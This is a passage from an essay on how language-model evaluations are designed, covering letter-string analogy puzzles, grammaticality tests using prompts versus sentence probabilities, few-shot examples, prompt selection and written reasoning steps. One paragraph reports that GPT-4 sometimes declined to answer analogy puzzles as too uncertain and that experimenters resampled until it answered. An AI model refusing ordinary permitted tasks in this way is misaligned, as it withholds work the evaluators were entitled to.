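Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that language models struggle with puzzles in a shuffled alphabet because solving them requires converting letters into positions, and the models are bad at counting along a list. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of their puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to look up the letters' positions. When the experimenters told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing helped somewhat but left it well below the human level. In a separate test, GPT-4 could say how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

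Webb and colleagues' procedure for the code-running version also included a step like Harding and Sharadin's. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain. They treated these refusals as non-attempts and generated new responses until it answered. This is a mild use of the idea, since one can recognize a refusal without knowing the solution.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. They say the solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in an unfamiliar order, which is what they designed the test to measure. For example, a solver can tell what follows *c* without knowing that *p* is the 21st letter. They had also checked whether the models could do this, and GPT-4 named the next letter in a new alphabet every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They add that Hofstadter wanted to keep arithmetic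 out of these puzzles, so they think a solution that subtracts positions goes against the spirit of the test.

The 10.8% and the near-perfect checks measure different things. GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbor but could not measure the distance between two letters. (The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.) A puzzle built on adjacent letters requires only finding the neighbor, but half of Webb and colleagues' puzzles involved a step of two places, so the solver has to apply "next" twice and keep track of having done so. Millière and Rathkopf make this point in Webb and colleagues' defense. People must keep track of steps too, but this is easy for them when they can look back at the alphabet, while for a model it may be a serious obstacle.

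Counting is a genuine demand by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, because performance rose sharply when code did the counting. Whether it is auxiliary depends on what analogical reasoning is. If analogical reasoning means seeing which relation holds in one string and applying it to another, then working out letter positions is a preliminary step, and Webb and colleagues were right to let code handle it. If it also includes handling familiar relations in an unfamiliar order, then the code did part of what the test was meant to measure. Hofstadter's intentions can't settle this, because people may use his puzzles to measure something he didn't have in mind.

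The correct answer to a letter-string puzzle is partly a matter of judgment. Lewis and Mitchell point out that these puzzles have no single correct solution, and that they scored answers by Webb and colleagues' intuitions about which one shows abstract reasoning. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed some other valid rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people. Unlike an answer key for addition, which records facts of arithmetic, the key for these puzzles records what a few researchers considered the best way to continue a pattern, a judgment most people happen to share.

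*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* shows how much depends on the evaluator's decision. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, separates a model's "natural capability" at a task from its "intrinsic capability". Natural capability is the probability that the model succeeds unaided. Intrinsic capability is the probability that it succeeds when the experimenter supplies correct results for the task's prerequisites:

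intrinsic capability = P(success | do(prerequisites = correct))

The "do" means that the experimenter puts the prerequisites in place instead of waiting for the model to get them right. The formula is clear and measurable, but the experimenter has to list the prerequisites first. If the list includes letter positions, GPT-4's intrinsic capability at these puzzles may well be near the human level. If the list is empty, the only figure is 21.7%. Both figures would be accurate, and calling one "intrinsic" does not make it the model's real competence.

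Studies of models' internal workings have located the difficulty more precisely. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports on puzzles in which the first letter of a string changes to the previous letter of the alphabet. Given two worked examples, a Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it copied an unchanged letter correctly every time. It had apparently learned which part of the string to leave alone but had trouble finding the previous letter. Webb and colleagues could call that a failure in an auxiliary step, but Lewis and Mitchell could reply that "previous" is one of the concepts being tested.

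*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) fits Lewis and Mitchell's view better. Llama-3.1 70B also became less accurate as the alphabet departed further from its usual order. The experimenters looked for an internal representation of "next" shared across tasks but did not find one, because the representations clustered separately by task. This suggests that the model used several task-specific methods rather than one general concept. The experimenters acknowledge that differences between the tasks, such as the alphabet printed in some of the prompts, might also explain the separation.

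Newer models have made the original failure look less fundamental. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models Webb and colleagues' 1,200 puzzles. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of those with adjacent letters and 97.3% of those with a step of two, where people in the earlier study had averaged 51.5%. At low effort, it solved 89.3% of the adjacent-letter puzzles. Kimi-K3 scored 90.5% and 85.3% on the two sets, but GLM-5.3 scored only 58.7% and 29.5%. Long and colleagues do not say whether any of the models could run code.

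The claim that GPT-5.4 succeeds on these puzzles is secure, and an evaluator can make it without deciding whether counting is part of analogy. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a hidden competence in 2023, since GPT-5.4 is a different model. The result also may not extend to other alphabets, because every puzzle used the same shuffled one, which Hodel and West published in 2023 and Webb and colleagues adopted. Its order was new to GPT-3 but may now be in the training data. Testing a new alphabet would be an easy check, and Long and colleagues recommend trying others.

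## Grammar: asking for a judgment or reading probabilities

An evaluator can test whether a language model knows that "Every child have studied" is ungrammatical by asking it, or by comparing the probability it assigns to that sentence with the probability it assigns to "Every child has studied". The two methods gave very different results with the models of 2022 and 2023, and researchers disagreed about which method showed what the models knew. Those models are out of date, but researchers still use both methods and argue about which to choose.

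Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada began the dispute in 2023. They asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences, some grammatical and some not, was correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT. People did better, especially on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci2 was right 59% of the time and davinci3 56%, not far above guessing. The models tended to answer yes whatever the sentence, and they often changed their answers when asked the same question again, whereas people mostly stuck to theirs. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge the way people can whether a sentence is well formed.

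### Surprisal and minimal pairs

The second method starts from the probability of a whole sentence. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives a tiny number, so researchers work with log probabilities, which they can add instead. Surprisal is log probability with the sign reversed:

surprisal of wₙ = −log₂ P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

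A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in a single respect, which makes one grammatical and the other not. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the pair about the child. The following table works it through with made-up probabilities and one token per word:

| Position | "Every child has studied" | "Every child have studied" |
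|---|---|---|
| First word | 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) | 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) |
| Second word | 1 in 64 (6 bits) | 1 in 64 (6 bits) |
| Third word | 1 in 64 (6 bits) | 1 in 2,048 (11 bits) |
| Fourth word | 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) | 1 in 2,048 (11 bits) |
| Whole sentence | 32 bits | 38 bits |

The difference of 6 bits means the grammatical sentence is 2⁶, or 64, times as probable as the other, so the model passes this item. It could pass even if the word "grammatical" had never appeared in its training data.

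Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied this method to Dentella's sentences. They paired each sentence with one that used the same words as far as possible and differed only in the grammatical feature under test. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, in which clauses sit inside other clauses, as in "The nurse the doctor the patient thanked hired left". People had also done badly on that construction, with 47.1% correct. The less surprising a sentence was to the models relative to its partner, the more likely people had been to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

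Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also repeated the direct question, because the original experiment had let the models answer freely while people pressed one of two keys. When the models had to reply with a single letter, C for correct or N for not correct, the bias toward yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Dentella's group objected to the scoring, noting that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a C. The group also pointed out that the sentences had been online for some time, so the newer models might have seen them in training.

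Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods on 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Base models have not been fine-tuned to answer questions. For the direct question, Hu and Frank showed each model both sentences of a pair and asked which was more grammatically correct, 1 or 2. They then compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" instead of having the model write an answer. Both methods therefore read probabilities, either of the sentences themselves or of an answer about them.

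The models generally did better when Hu and Frank read the sentences' probabilities than when they asked the models for a judgment, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This supports the idea that weaker models cope poorly with the extra demand of answering the question. The support is modest for grammar, where the statistical test only just reached significance (p = 0.046). The Pythia and OLMo models, two of the five families, scored close to chance on the question at every size tested. Hu and Frank also used only one wording of the question.

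### Why no threshold works

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models had received credit for ranking two. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, some level of surprisal should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when Dentella's group had asked the models for judgments. Across Hu and Frank's 13 models, the best thresholds classified between 55% and 61% of sentences correctly, both on Dentella's sentences and on BLiMP, a much larger collection of minimal pairs.

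Leivada, Günther and Dentella used the correct answers to choose each threshold, then scored it on the same sentences. This should inflate the models' scores, as picking the best of two hundred prompts does. The models still did poorly, so the negative result is stronger than it would be if the thresholds had been chosen on different sentences.

The near-perfect scores on pairs and the poor thresholds are compatible, because grammar is only one of the things that affect a sentence's probability. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long sentences have high surprisal, and so do sentences with rare words. If "since breakfast" adds 18 bits to "Every child has studied", the longer sentence is grammatical but has a surprisal of 50 bits, well above the 38 bits of the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". Within a pair, length and vocabulary are nearly the same,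 so their effects largely cancel out.

Suppose that a grammatical error always adds exactly 6 bits to a sentence's surprisal, and that the surprisal of grammatical sentences follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 bits. The model then ranks every minimal pair correctly. But the curves for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap almost completely, so the best threshold classifies only about 56% of sentences correctly. A model could therefore respond to every error in the test and still produce results like those of Leivada, Günther and Dentella.

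Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this reply into a theory. They assume that a writer starts with a message *m* and puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

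A message in this sense includes the choice of wording, so each message has only one correct form. Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, and they usually produce something close to the correct form. For a grammatical sentence *s* and an ungrammatical partner *s′* that express the same message, the sum simplifies to:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The term A covers how many different errors the writer could have made and how probable the neighboring messages are. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues treat it as roughly constant. When an evaluator subtracts one line from the other, the probability of the message cancels, leaving only the penalty for the error. With unrelated sentences, the difference in the messages' probabilities can easily outweigh the penalty. GPT-2, for instance, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably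 because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and larger differences in probability went with larger differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. When they pooled the English sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, but the models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. The 75% figure comes from scores corrected for length or word frequency, so such corrections seem to provide part of the benefit of pairing.

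The overlap is only weak evidence for the theory, because a model with no knowledge of grammar would show it too. But such a model would rank only about half of well-built pairs correctly, so almost all the evidence that models are sensitive to grammar comes from the pairs.

### Cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) then asked whether grammatical errors have any distinctive effect on surprisal, in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in several ways. "Cold beer" is less common but fine, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is strange, and "cold laptops" is nonsensical. In all eight models they tested, nonsensical endings raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones did. Strange endings raised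 it about as much as ungrammatical ones in seven of the models, and more in the eighth.

Leivada and colleagues argue that earlier experiments could not have revealed this, because they used pairs in which only the grammar was wrong, leaving grammar as the only available explanation for a rise in surprisal. They compare this to judging whether a dish is too salty from a diner's expression. The method works if only the salt varies between dishes, but diners also grimace at too much oregano.

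The experiment shows that high surprisal alone doesn't establish that a sentence is ungrammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would agree, because on their theory a craving for laptops is an improbable message. The two groups still disagree about whether a controlled comparison can reveal grammatical knowledge, and the diner analogy supports the view that it can. If a diner grimaces whenever the cook adds salt and changes nothing else, that is good evidence that the diner can taste salt. As Leivada and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment is also limited because its only ungrammatical pattern puts the adjective after the noun, which is normal in Spanish, and the models had learned from text in several languages.

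Leivada, Günther and Dentella also objected that grammaticality is not a matter of degree, so it makes no sense to ask which of two sentences is *more* grammatical. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that this may be true of single sentences, while the strength of a preference within a pair still comes in degrees. People can also judge a sentence on its own, which comparing the probabilities of two sentences doesn't do. But models may still have the information needed for such judgments. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal states, and it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did.

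### Asking newer models

Direct questions work much better with newer models, at least when the model can compare two sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 open models on emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical, so the test measures a related skill, judging which sentence fits the context, rather than grammaticality in the strict sense.

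Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. When he compared the probabilities of the sentences, every model did better than chance. When he showed the models both sentences and asked which was better, the small models did poorly, but the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly 95.3% of the time, far more often than when he compared its probabilities. The best Qwen3.5 model reached 91.3%.

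Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time, which is closest to what Dentella's group did, gave much weaker results. Pasternak's scoring was lenient because it still compared the two sentences in each pair. A model that said yes to both would pass if it gave yes a higher probability for the grammatical sentence, so a general bias toward yes would not have lowered its score. He acknowledges that a better prompt might have helped.

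These figures and GPT-4's results from 2024 show that not all language models fail as davinci2 and davinci3 did. For many commercial models, outsiders also have no method other than asking for a judgment. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Reasons for preferring probability

Hu and Levy's reason for preferring sentence probabilities doesn't depend on how often they agree with the answer key, so the circularity objection doesn't apply directly. Their reason is that computing next-token probabilities is a language model's basic operation, whereas answering a question about a sentence also requires understanding the question and reporting a result. For example, they compare two ways to find out whether a model predicts "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The evaluator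 can read the two words' probabilities at that point, or can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. The first method is authoritative here because the next-token probability is the model's prediction, and an answer that disagreed with it would be a false report.

This argument is weaker for grammar. A sentence's probability is by definition the model's prediction, but inferring the model's grammatical competence from it requires a theory, such as the one Hu, Wilcox and colleagues proposed two years later.

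Hu and Frank's reason for calling the probability method less demanding is also independent of the scores. They judged a test's demands to be low when it matched what the model was trained to do or narrowed the possible answers. They admit that their notion of a demand is informal, but an evaluator can apply both criteria without knowing which sentences are grammatical. The evaluator doesn't need that knowledge to apply Millière and Rathkopf's requirement that an auxiliary demand be conceptually independent of the competence, either. Hu and Frank also predicted that the gap between the two methods' scores would be largest in the weakest models, so their hypothesis could have failed even if the probability method had always given higher scores.

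Pasternak's results are a useful test of these reasons, because his larger models score higher with direct questions than with probabilities. An evaluator who always takes the higher score would use probabilities for small models and direct questions for large ones, while one who follows Hu and Levy's argument would use probabilities for both and accept the lower score for the large models.

In a third response, Pasternak argues that reading probabilities can impose a demand of its own. Models seldom put words in bold without a reason, so both sentences in his pairs are unlikely outputs, and this may obscure the difference between them. In the forced choice, the emphasis is already in the text the model receives, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have produced it. Pasternak proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, so on its own it could look like an excuse for a failure.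 But it also implies that making the emphasis even stranger should hurt the probability method more than the forced choice. This happened when he replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols such as "$:#". The number of cases in which forced choice clearly beat probability rose from five to twelve.

A test can therefore match the training objective and still contain an auxiliary demand. Pasternak's procedure also shows how an evaluator can use scores without circular reasoning. Pasternak used the scores to form a hypothesis about which factor might be interfering, then tested it with a new experiment whose outcome the scores did not guarantee.

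Pasternak doubts that either method has to be the true measure. A model might use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce one, much as people understand constructions they never use. He cites a 2025 study by Song, Hu and Mahowald, which looked for evidence that models use their own sentence probabilities when they judge grammar and found none. Pasternak notes that this is only a failure to find an effect. If the result holds up, however, "the model's competence in grammar" covers two abilities, and an evaluator should say which one a score measures.

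### What the experimenter already knows

Whoever builds a minimal pair has to know which sentence is grammatical. Leivada and colleagues think the model gets credit for some of what this knowledge contributes. They imagine pairing a person who has post-traumatic stress disorder with one who does not, and finding that the first reports less satisfaction with life on a questionnaire. The questionnaire appears to detect the disorder, but it could not diagnose someone whose condition was unknown.

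The model processes each sentence separately, and nothing in the input marks either one as correct, so the experimenter's knowledge doesn't reach the model as the questioner's expression reached Clever Hans. If the experimenter had mixed up the labels, the probabilities would be the same and only the score would change. The task-success claim is therefore sound if the evaluator claims only that the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in closely matched pairs. The argument about diagnosis counts against a different claim, that the model's probabilities can identify an ungrammatical sentence without a matched sentence for comparison, which the threshold results had already refuted.

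Claims about which rule the model follows are harder to support. A model would assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied" if it had learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, but also if it had learned only that "has" follows "child" more often than "have" does. Leivada, Günther and Dentella suggested an explanation of this kind when they wrote that models may assign higher probabilities to well-formed sentences simply because the training data contains more of them.

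A better pair would be one where the two rules give different verbs. After "The keys to the cabinet", the plural subject requires "are", but a model that relied on the nearest noun, "cabinet", would prefer "is". To construct this pair, the evaluator has to know the agreement rule and think of an alternative to it. As with 68 + 57 and the quadder, the result can rule out that alternative but not all the others.

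The answer key is also less certain here than in arithmetic. Dentella's group marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people in their own experiment accepted it. They also marked sentences that use "themselves" for one person as wrong, and some participants accepted every such sentence. Dentella's group attributed people's departures from the key to performance factors. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues thought many of these speakers have a slightly different grammar.

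Conversely, the key counts some center-embedded sentences as correct although people scored below chance on them. Linguists usually say that such sentences follow the rules of English but overload memory. That explanation relies on what speakers would accept under better conditions, so the key used to test the models already depends on distinguishing people's competence from their performance.

GPT-4's better-than-human score shows that it agreed with the experimenters' coding more often than the participants did. That doesn't show that it knows English better than English speakers do. The correlations that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues found are less affected by this problem, because they compare the models' preferences with how many people accepted each sentence, rather than with the experimenters' coding.

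## Prompts, examples and written reasoning

A prompt usually contains more than the question. An evaluator may add solved examples of similar questions. The evaluator may also have tried several wordings on questions with known answers and kept the one that scored best. A prompt that tells the model which steps to take may give it part of the method. All of these add the evaluator's knowledge of the task to the background conditions, but in very different amounts. The amount largely determines whether a success still counts as the model's own.

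### Examples and nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the inner subject and verb, "man" and "holds", sit between the outer pair, "keys" and "are". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) gave the beginnings of such sentences to four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They checked whether the correct form of each verb was more probable than the wrong one. Without a phrase like "near the cabinets", the models made few mistakes on the inner verb. With such a phrase, they did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in this example, preferring "hold" to "holds".

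*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people did better than chance on sentences of this kind. The participants were 61 psychology students who read Italian sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. They had instructions, and they practiced on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After every answer, the screen showed "Bravo!" if they were right and "Peccato..." ("Too bad...") if they were wrong. Across 540 sentences, this feedback gave them a lot of information about what the experimenters counted as correct, while GPT-2 received none.

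Andrew Lampinen objected that this made the comparison unfair. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how Lampinen tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion weights, after putting either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences, while the larger one beat them on almost every type of sentence. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models coped with deeper nesting than the human participants had been tested on.

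These results refute the claim that transformers fail at nesting "unlike humans". It is harder to say how much the examples contributed, because the experiment that included them also used a bigger model than GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect, because the model stayed the same.

### Clarifying a task or teaching it

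The examples may have indicated what kind of text would follow. A language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, and people also make more agreement errors when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. A careless writer might well write "The keys that the man near the cabinets hold", whereas two correct sentences suggest a careful writer. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

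Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, offer a theory on which examples work in roughly this way. They treat the prompt as evidence about which of many tasks, all learned in training, the text belongs to. Suppose a model has learned both addition and multiplication and receives "3 ? 4 =", where the symbol could stand for either. By Bayes' rule, if each example carries the same weight:

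odds of addition after n examples = initial odds × (how much more probable one example is under addition)ⁿ

Suppose multiplication starts out 20 times as likely as addition, and an example such as "5 ? 2 = 7" is 10 times as probable if the symbol means plus than if it means times. Multiplication is still favored 2 to 1 after one such example, but addition is favored 5 to 1 after two. The example "2 ? 2 = 4" would not help, since it fits both operations. Jiao and colleagues derive a threshold of this general kind, and they criticize an earlier theory for implying that examples always reduce ambiguity.

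This theory can't show that the examples in a particular experiment clarified the task rather than taught it, because it assumes that the model learned the tasks in training. A better argument is that two examples can convey very little. Two sentences with the right verbs fit many rules, just as sums of small numbers fit both plus and quus. They fit "the inner verb agrees with its own subject", but they might also fit "the inner verb agrees with the second noun". A model that picked up the second rule from the examples could do well on every sentence of the same shape, but it would go wrong on deeper nesting, where the innermost subject is the third noun or later. Lampinen's models succeeded there too, so their preference for the real agreement rule came mostly from training. The examples may have made the models more likely to use that rule over others they already had.

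An evaluator could test this further by using examples with no nesting. If "The dog near the trees barks" helps as much as a nested example, the examples can't have taught the model how to handle nesting.

Examples can also show a model which standard the evaluator is using. Language models, like people, tend to reject center-embedded sentences as ungrammatical. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites an experiment by Hardt in which models judged these sentences almost perfectly after receiving examples. The examples may only have shown the models that the evaluator wanted linguists' judgments rather than ordinary readers'. The claim that the models can do the task holds either way, but the result doesn't establish that they really considered the sentences grammatical before they saw the examples.

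A model that chooses the right verbs may still not understand the sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports on six models that answered questions about who did what in sentences with one to six levels of nesting. As the nesting deepened, accuracy fell and the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences widened. The models apparently relied partly on knowledge of what usually happens, such as dogs chasing cats.

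### Picking the prompt that scores best

When people say that a model can learn a task from a few examples, they often leave out how they found the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers commonly chose a prompt by trying many on a large set of questions with known answers, then described the result as learning from a few examples. They call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only those few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

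They compared the two on a benchmark of facts that covers 41 relations, with an average of about 12 prompts for each, like "The birthplace of Dante was". They gave nine models five solved examples each time. To choose a prompt using only those five examples, they left out one at a time and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four. They also tried a related method in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it. Prompts chosen in these ways were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt according to the larger labeled set, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, leaving out one example at a time found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick.

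Some of the advantage of a prompt chosen by its score can be luck. Suppose an evaluator has a number of prompts that are all equally good, so that the model would answer 60% of questions correctly with any of them in the long run. The evaluator tries each prompt on the same small set of labeled questions and reports the highest score. If the prompts' errors are independent of one another, the reported score will average:

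| Prompts tried | 20 labeled questions | 200 labeled questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% |
| 50 | 83% | 68% |

If 50 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one gets 16 or more of 20 questions right. On new questions, that prompt's expected score is still 60%. Actual prompts tend to fail on some of the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller. Some prompts are also better than others, so part of the top prompt's lead may be real.

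Scoring the winning prompt on new questions corrects for luck, but Perez and colleagues' complaint still applies, because the evaluator used a large answer key to find the prompt. Choosing one of 12 prompts, however, conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information from the key, which is less than the answers to four yes-or-no questions. If the model then gets hundreds of new birthplaces right with the chosen prompt, those birthplaces were in its weights, because the choice of prompt could not have conveyed that much information. The finding of Perez and colleagues therefore counts against the claim that a model can *learn a task* from five examples, but not against the claim that it has stored the facts.

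This argument is less reassuring for other ways of finding prompts. A program that searches every possible sequence of several hundred tokens chooses among vastly more candidates, so its choice can convey more information. The 3.6 bits also exclude what the people who wrote the 12 prompts already knew about the task. This omission matters little for a prompt like "The birthplace of Dante was", but much more for one that contains a method for doing the task.

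### What written steps add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from all the earlier tokens at once, but it can build only on the results of the layer below. A model with four layers can therefore do at most four steps in sequence before it produces the next token. A longer question adds parallel work but no more steps. Each token the model writes then enters the bottom layer, and the steps begin again with that token as an intermediate result to build on.

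The natural way to find the final order of a row of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is to write down the order after every move. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this problem, with 60 possible results. Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the experimenters erased the written results just before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer immediately did well only when the list was short enough for their layers to track.

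*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. In the table, n is the length of the input. A finite-state machine reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, like the possible orders of the cups.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
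|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits of a fixed depth can compute (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | Little more, if anything; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where these steps help |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the order of the cups |
| Polynomially many, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

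These results concern idealized transformers and inputs that grow without limit. The claim that a linear number of steps adds anything also depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The theory therefore can't explain why the small model got 37 times 48 wrong when it had to reply with only a number. Circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer that multiplies without writing anything down. That model may have needed the steps because of how it learned rather than because of a limit shared by all transformers.

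Where the theory applies, it can support two opposed interpretations. Millière and Rathkopf would say that the written steps remove a computational bottleneck on a competence the model already has. The weights don't change, and the model produces every step itself. Similarly, we say that a woman can multiply six-digit numbers even if she needs paper. On the opposite interpretation, a model with written steps is a different and stronger system. He et al. prove that on some problems, no training could raise a transformer's accuracy above chance without the content of its written steps. If so, the steps cannot be unlocking something the model could already do in a single pass. Crediting the model with that competence would then be a mistake, like crediting an ordinary tortoise with the speed of Boghossian's idealized one.

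The comparison with the tortoise is wrong in one respect. The idealized tortoise has a new body, while a transformer that writes out its steps has the same weights and makes more passes through them. It is more like an ordinary tortoise with all day to cover a mile, which it can do without being fast. In the same way, an unaltered model can track a hundred moves in writing but not without writing them out. An evaluator makes a mistake only by leaving out whether the model wrote out its steps.

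For the circularity objection, it matters more whether the prompt or the model supplied the method. "Think step by step" contains no method, so a model that then multiplies correctly has chosen the steps itself. But suppose the prompt says to split the second number into tens and units, multiply the first number by each, and add the results. Success with this prompt shows that the model can follow a recipe and do simpler multiplications, but not that it could multiply larger numbers without one. Solved examples with the working written out fall in between. Jiao and colleagues think such examples show the model how to break a problem into simpler tasks it learned in training. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that merely telling models to write intermediate steps also helps, so imitating a supplied method can't be the whole explanation.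 An evaluator can measure the recipe's contribution by rerunning the test with only "Think step by step".

Written steps matter much more on some tasks than on others. He and colleagues tested open reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering, on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems. The models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points when the experimenters erased that reasoning. Shuffling its sentences did no harm, but order may still matter while the model is writing, because the experimenters shuffled the sentences afterward, when the answer could already be read off them.

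Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found a far smaller effect on the American law school admission test. Turning off built-in reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5 points on 1,037 questions. The models may still have written some reasoning in their replies, since this setting disables only the separate reasoning phase before the reply.

### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

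On clinical text, asking a model for written steps often lowers its score, which would seldom happen if the steps only removed a bottleneck. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real medical text in nine languages, such as diagnosing a disease or extracting information from a patient's record. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell with reasoning for 82 of the 95 models. Average scores fell at every level of model strength, and the weakest models had the largest drops, but all 19 models in the top fifth also scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point.

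Wu and colleagues did not optimize either prompt, but the direction of the effect stayed the same when they repeated the comparison on four models with four rewordings of each prompt. The losses were larger where the reasoning was longer, and smaller where it stuck closely to the medical concepts in the record. Another model flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and 25.4% of Llama 3.3's, and a clinician checked a sample of its judgments. Asking for reasoning adds the task of writing several paragraphs about a patient without inventing anything. Some of the drop may also come from formatting, because certain models often failed to give a usable answer after their reasoning.

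The detailed results for Qwen3-8B, a model that can run with or without a built-in reasoning phase, show that "written reasoning" is not a single condition:

| Qwen3-8B | Asked for only the answer | Asked for steps as well |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Built-in reasoning off | 33.9 | 33.3 |

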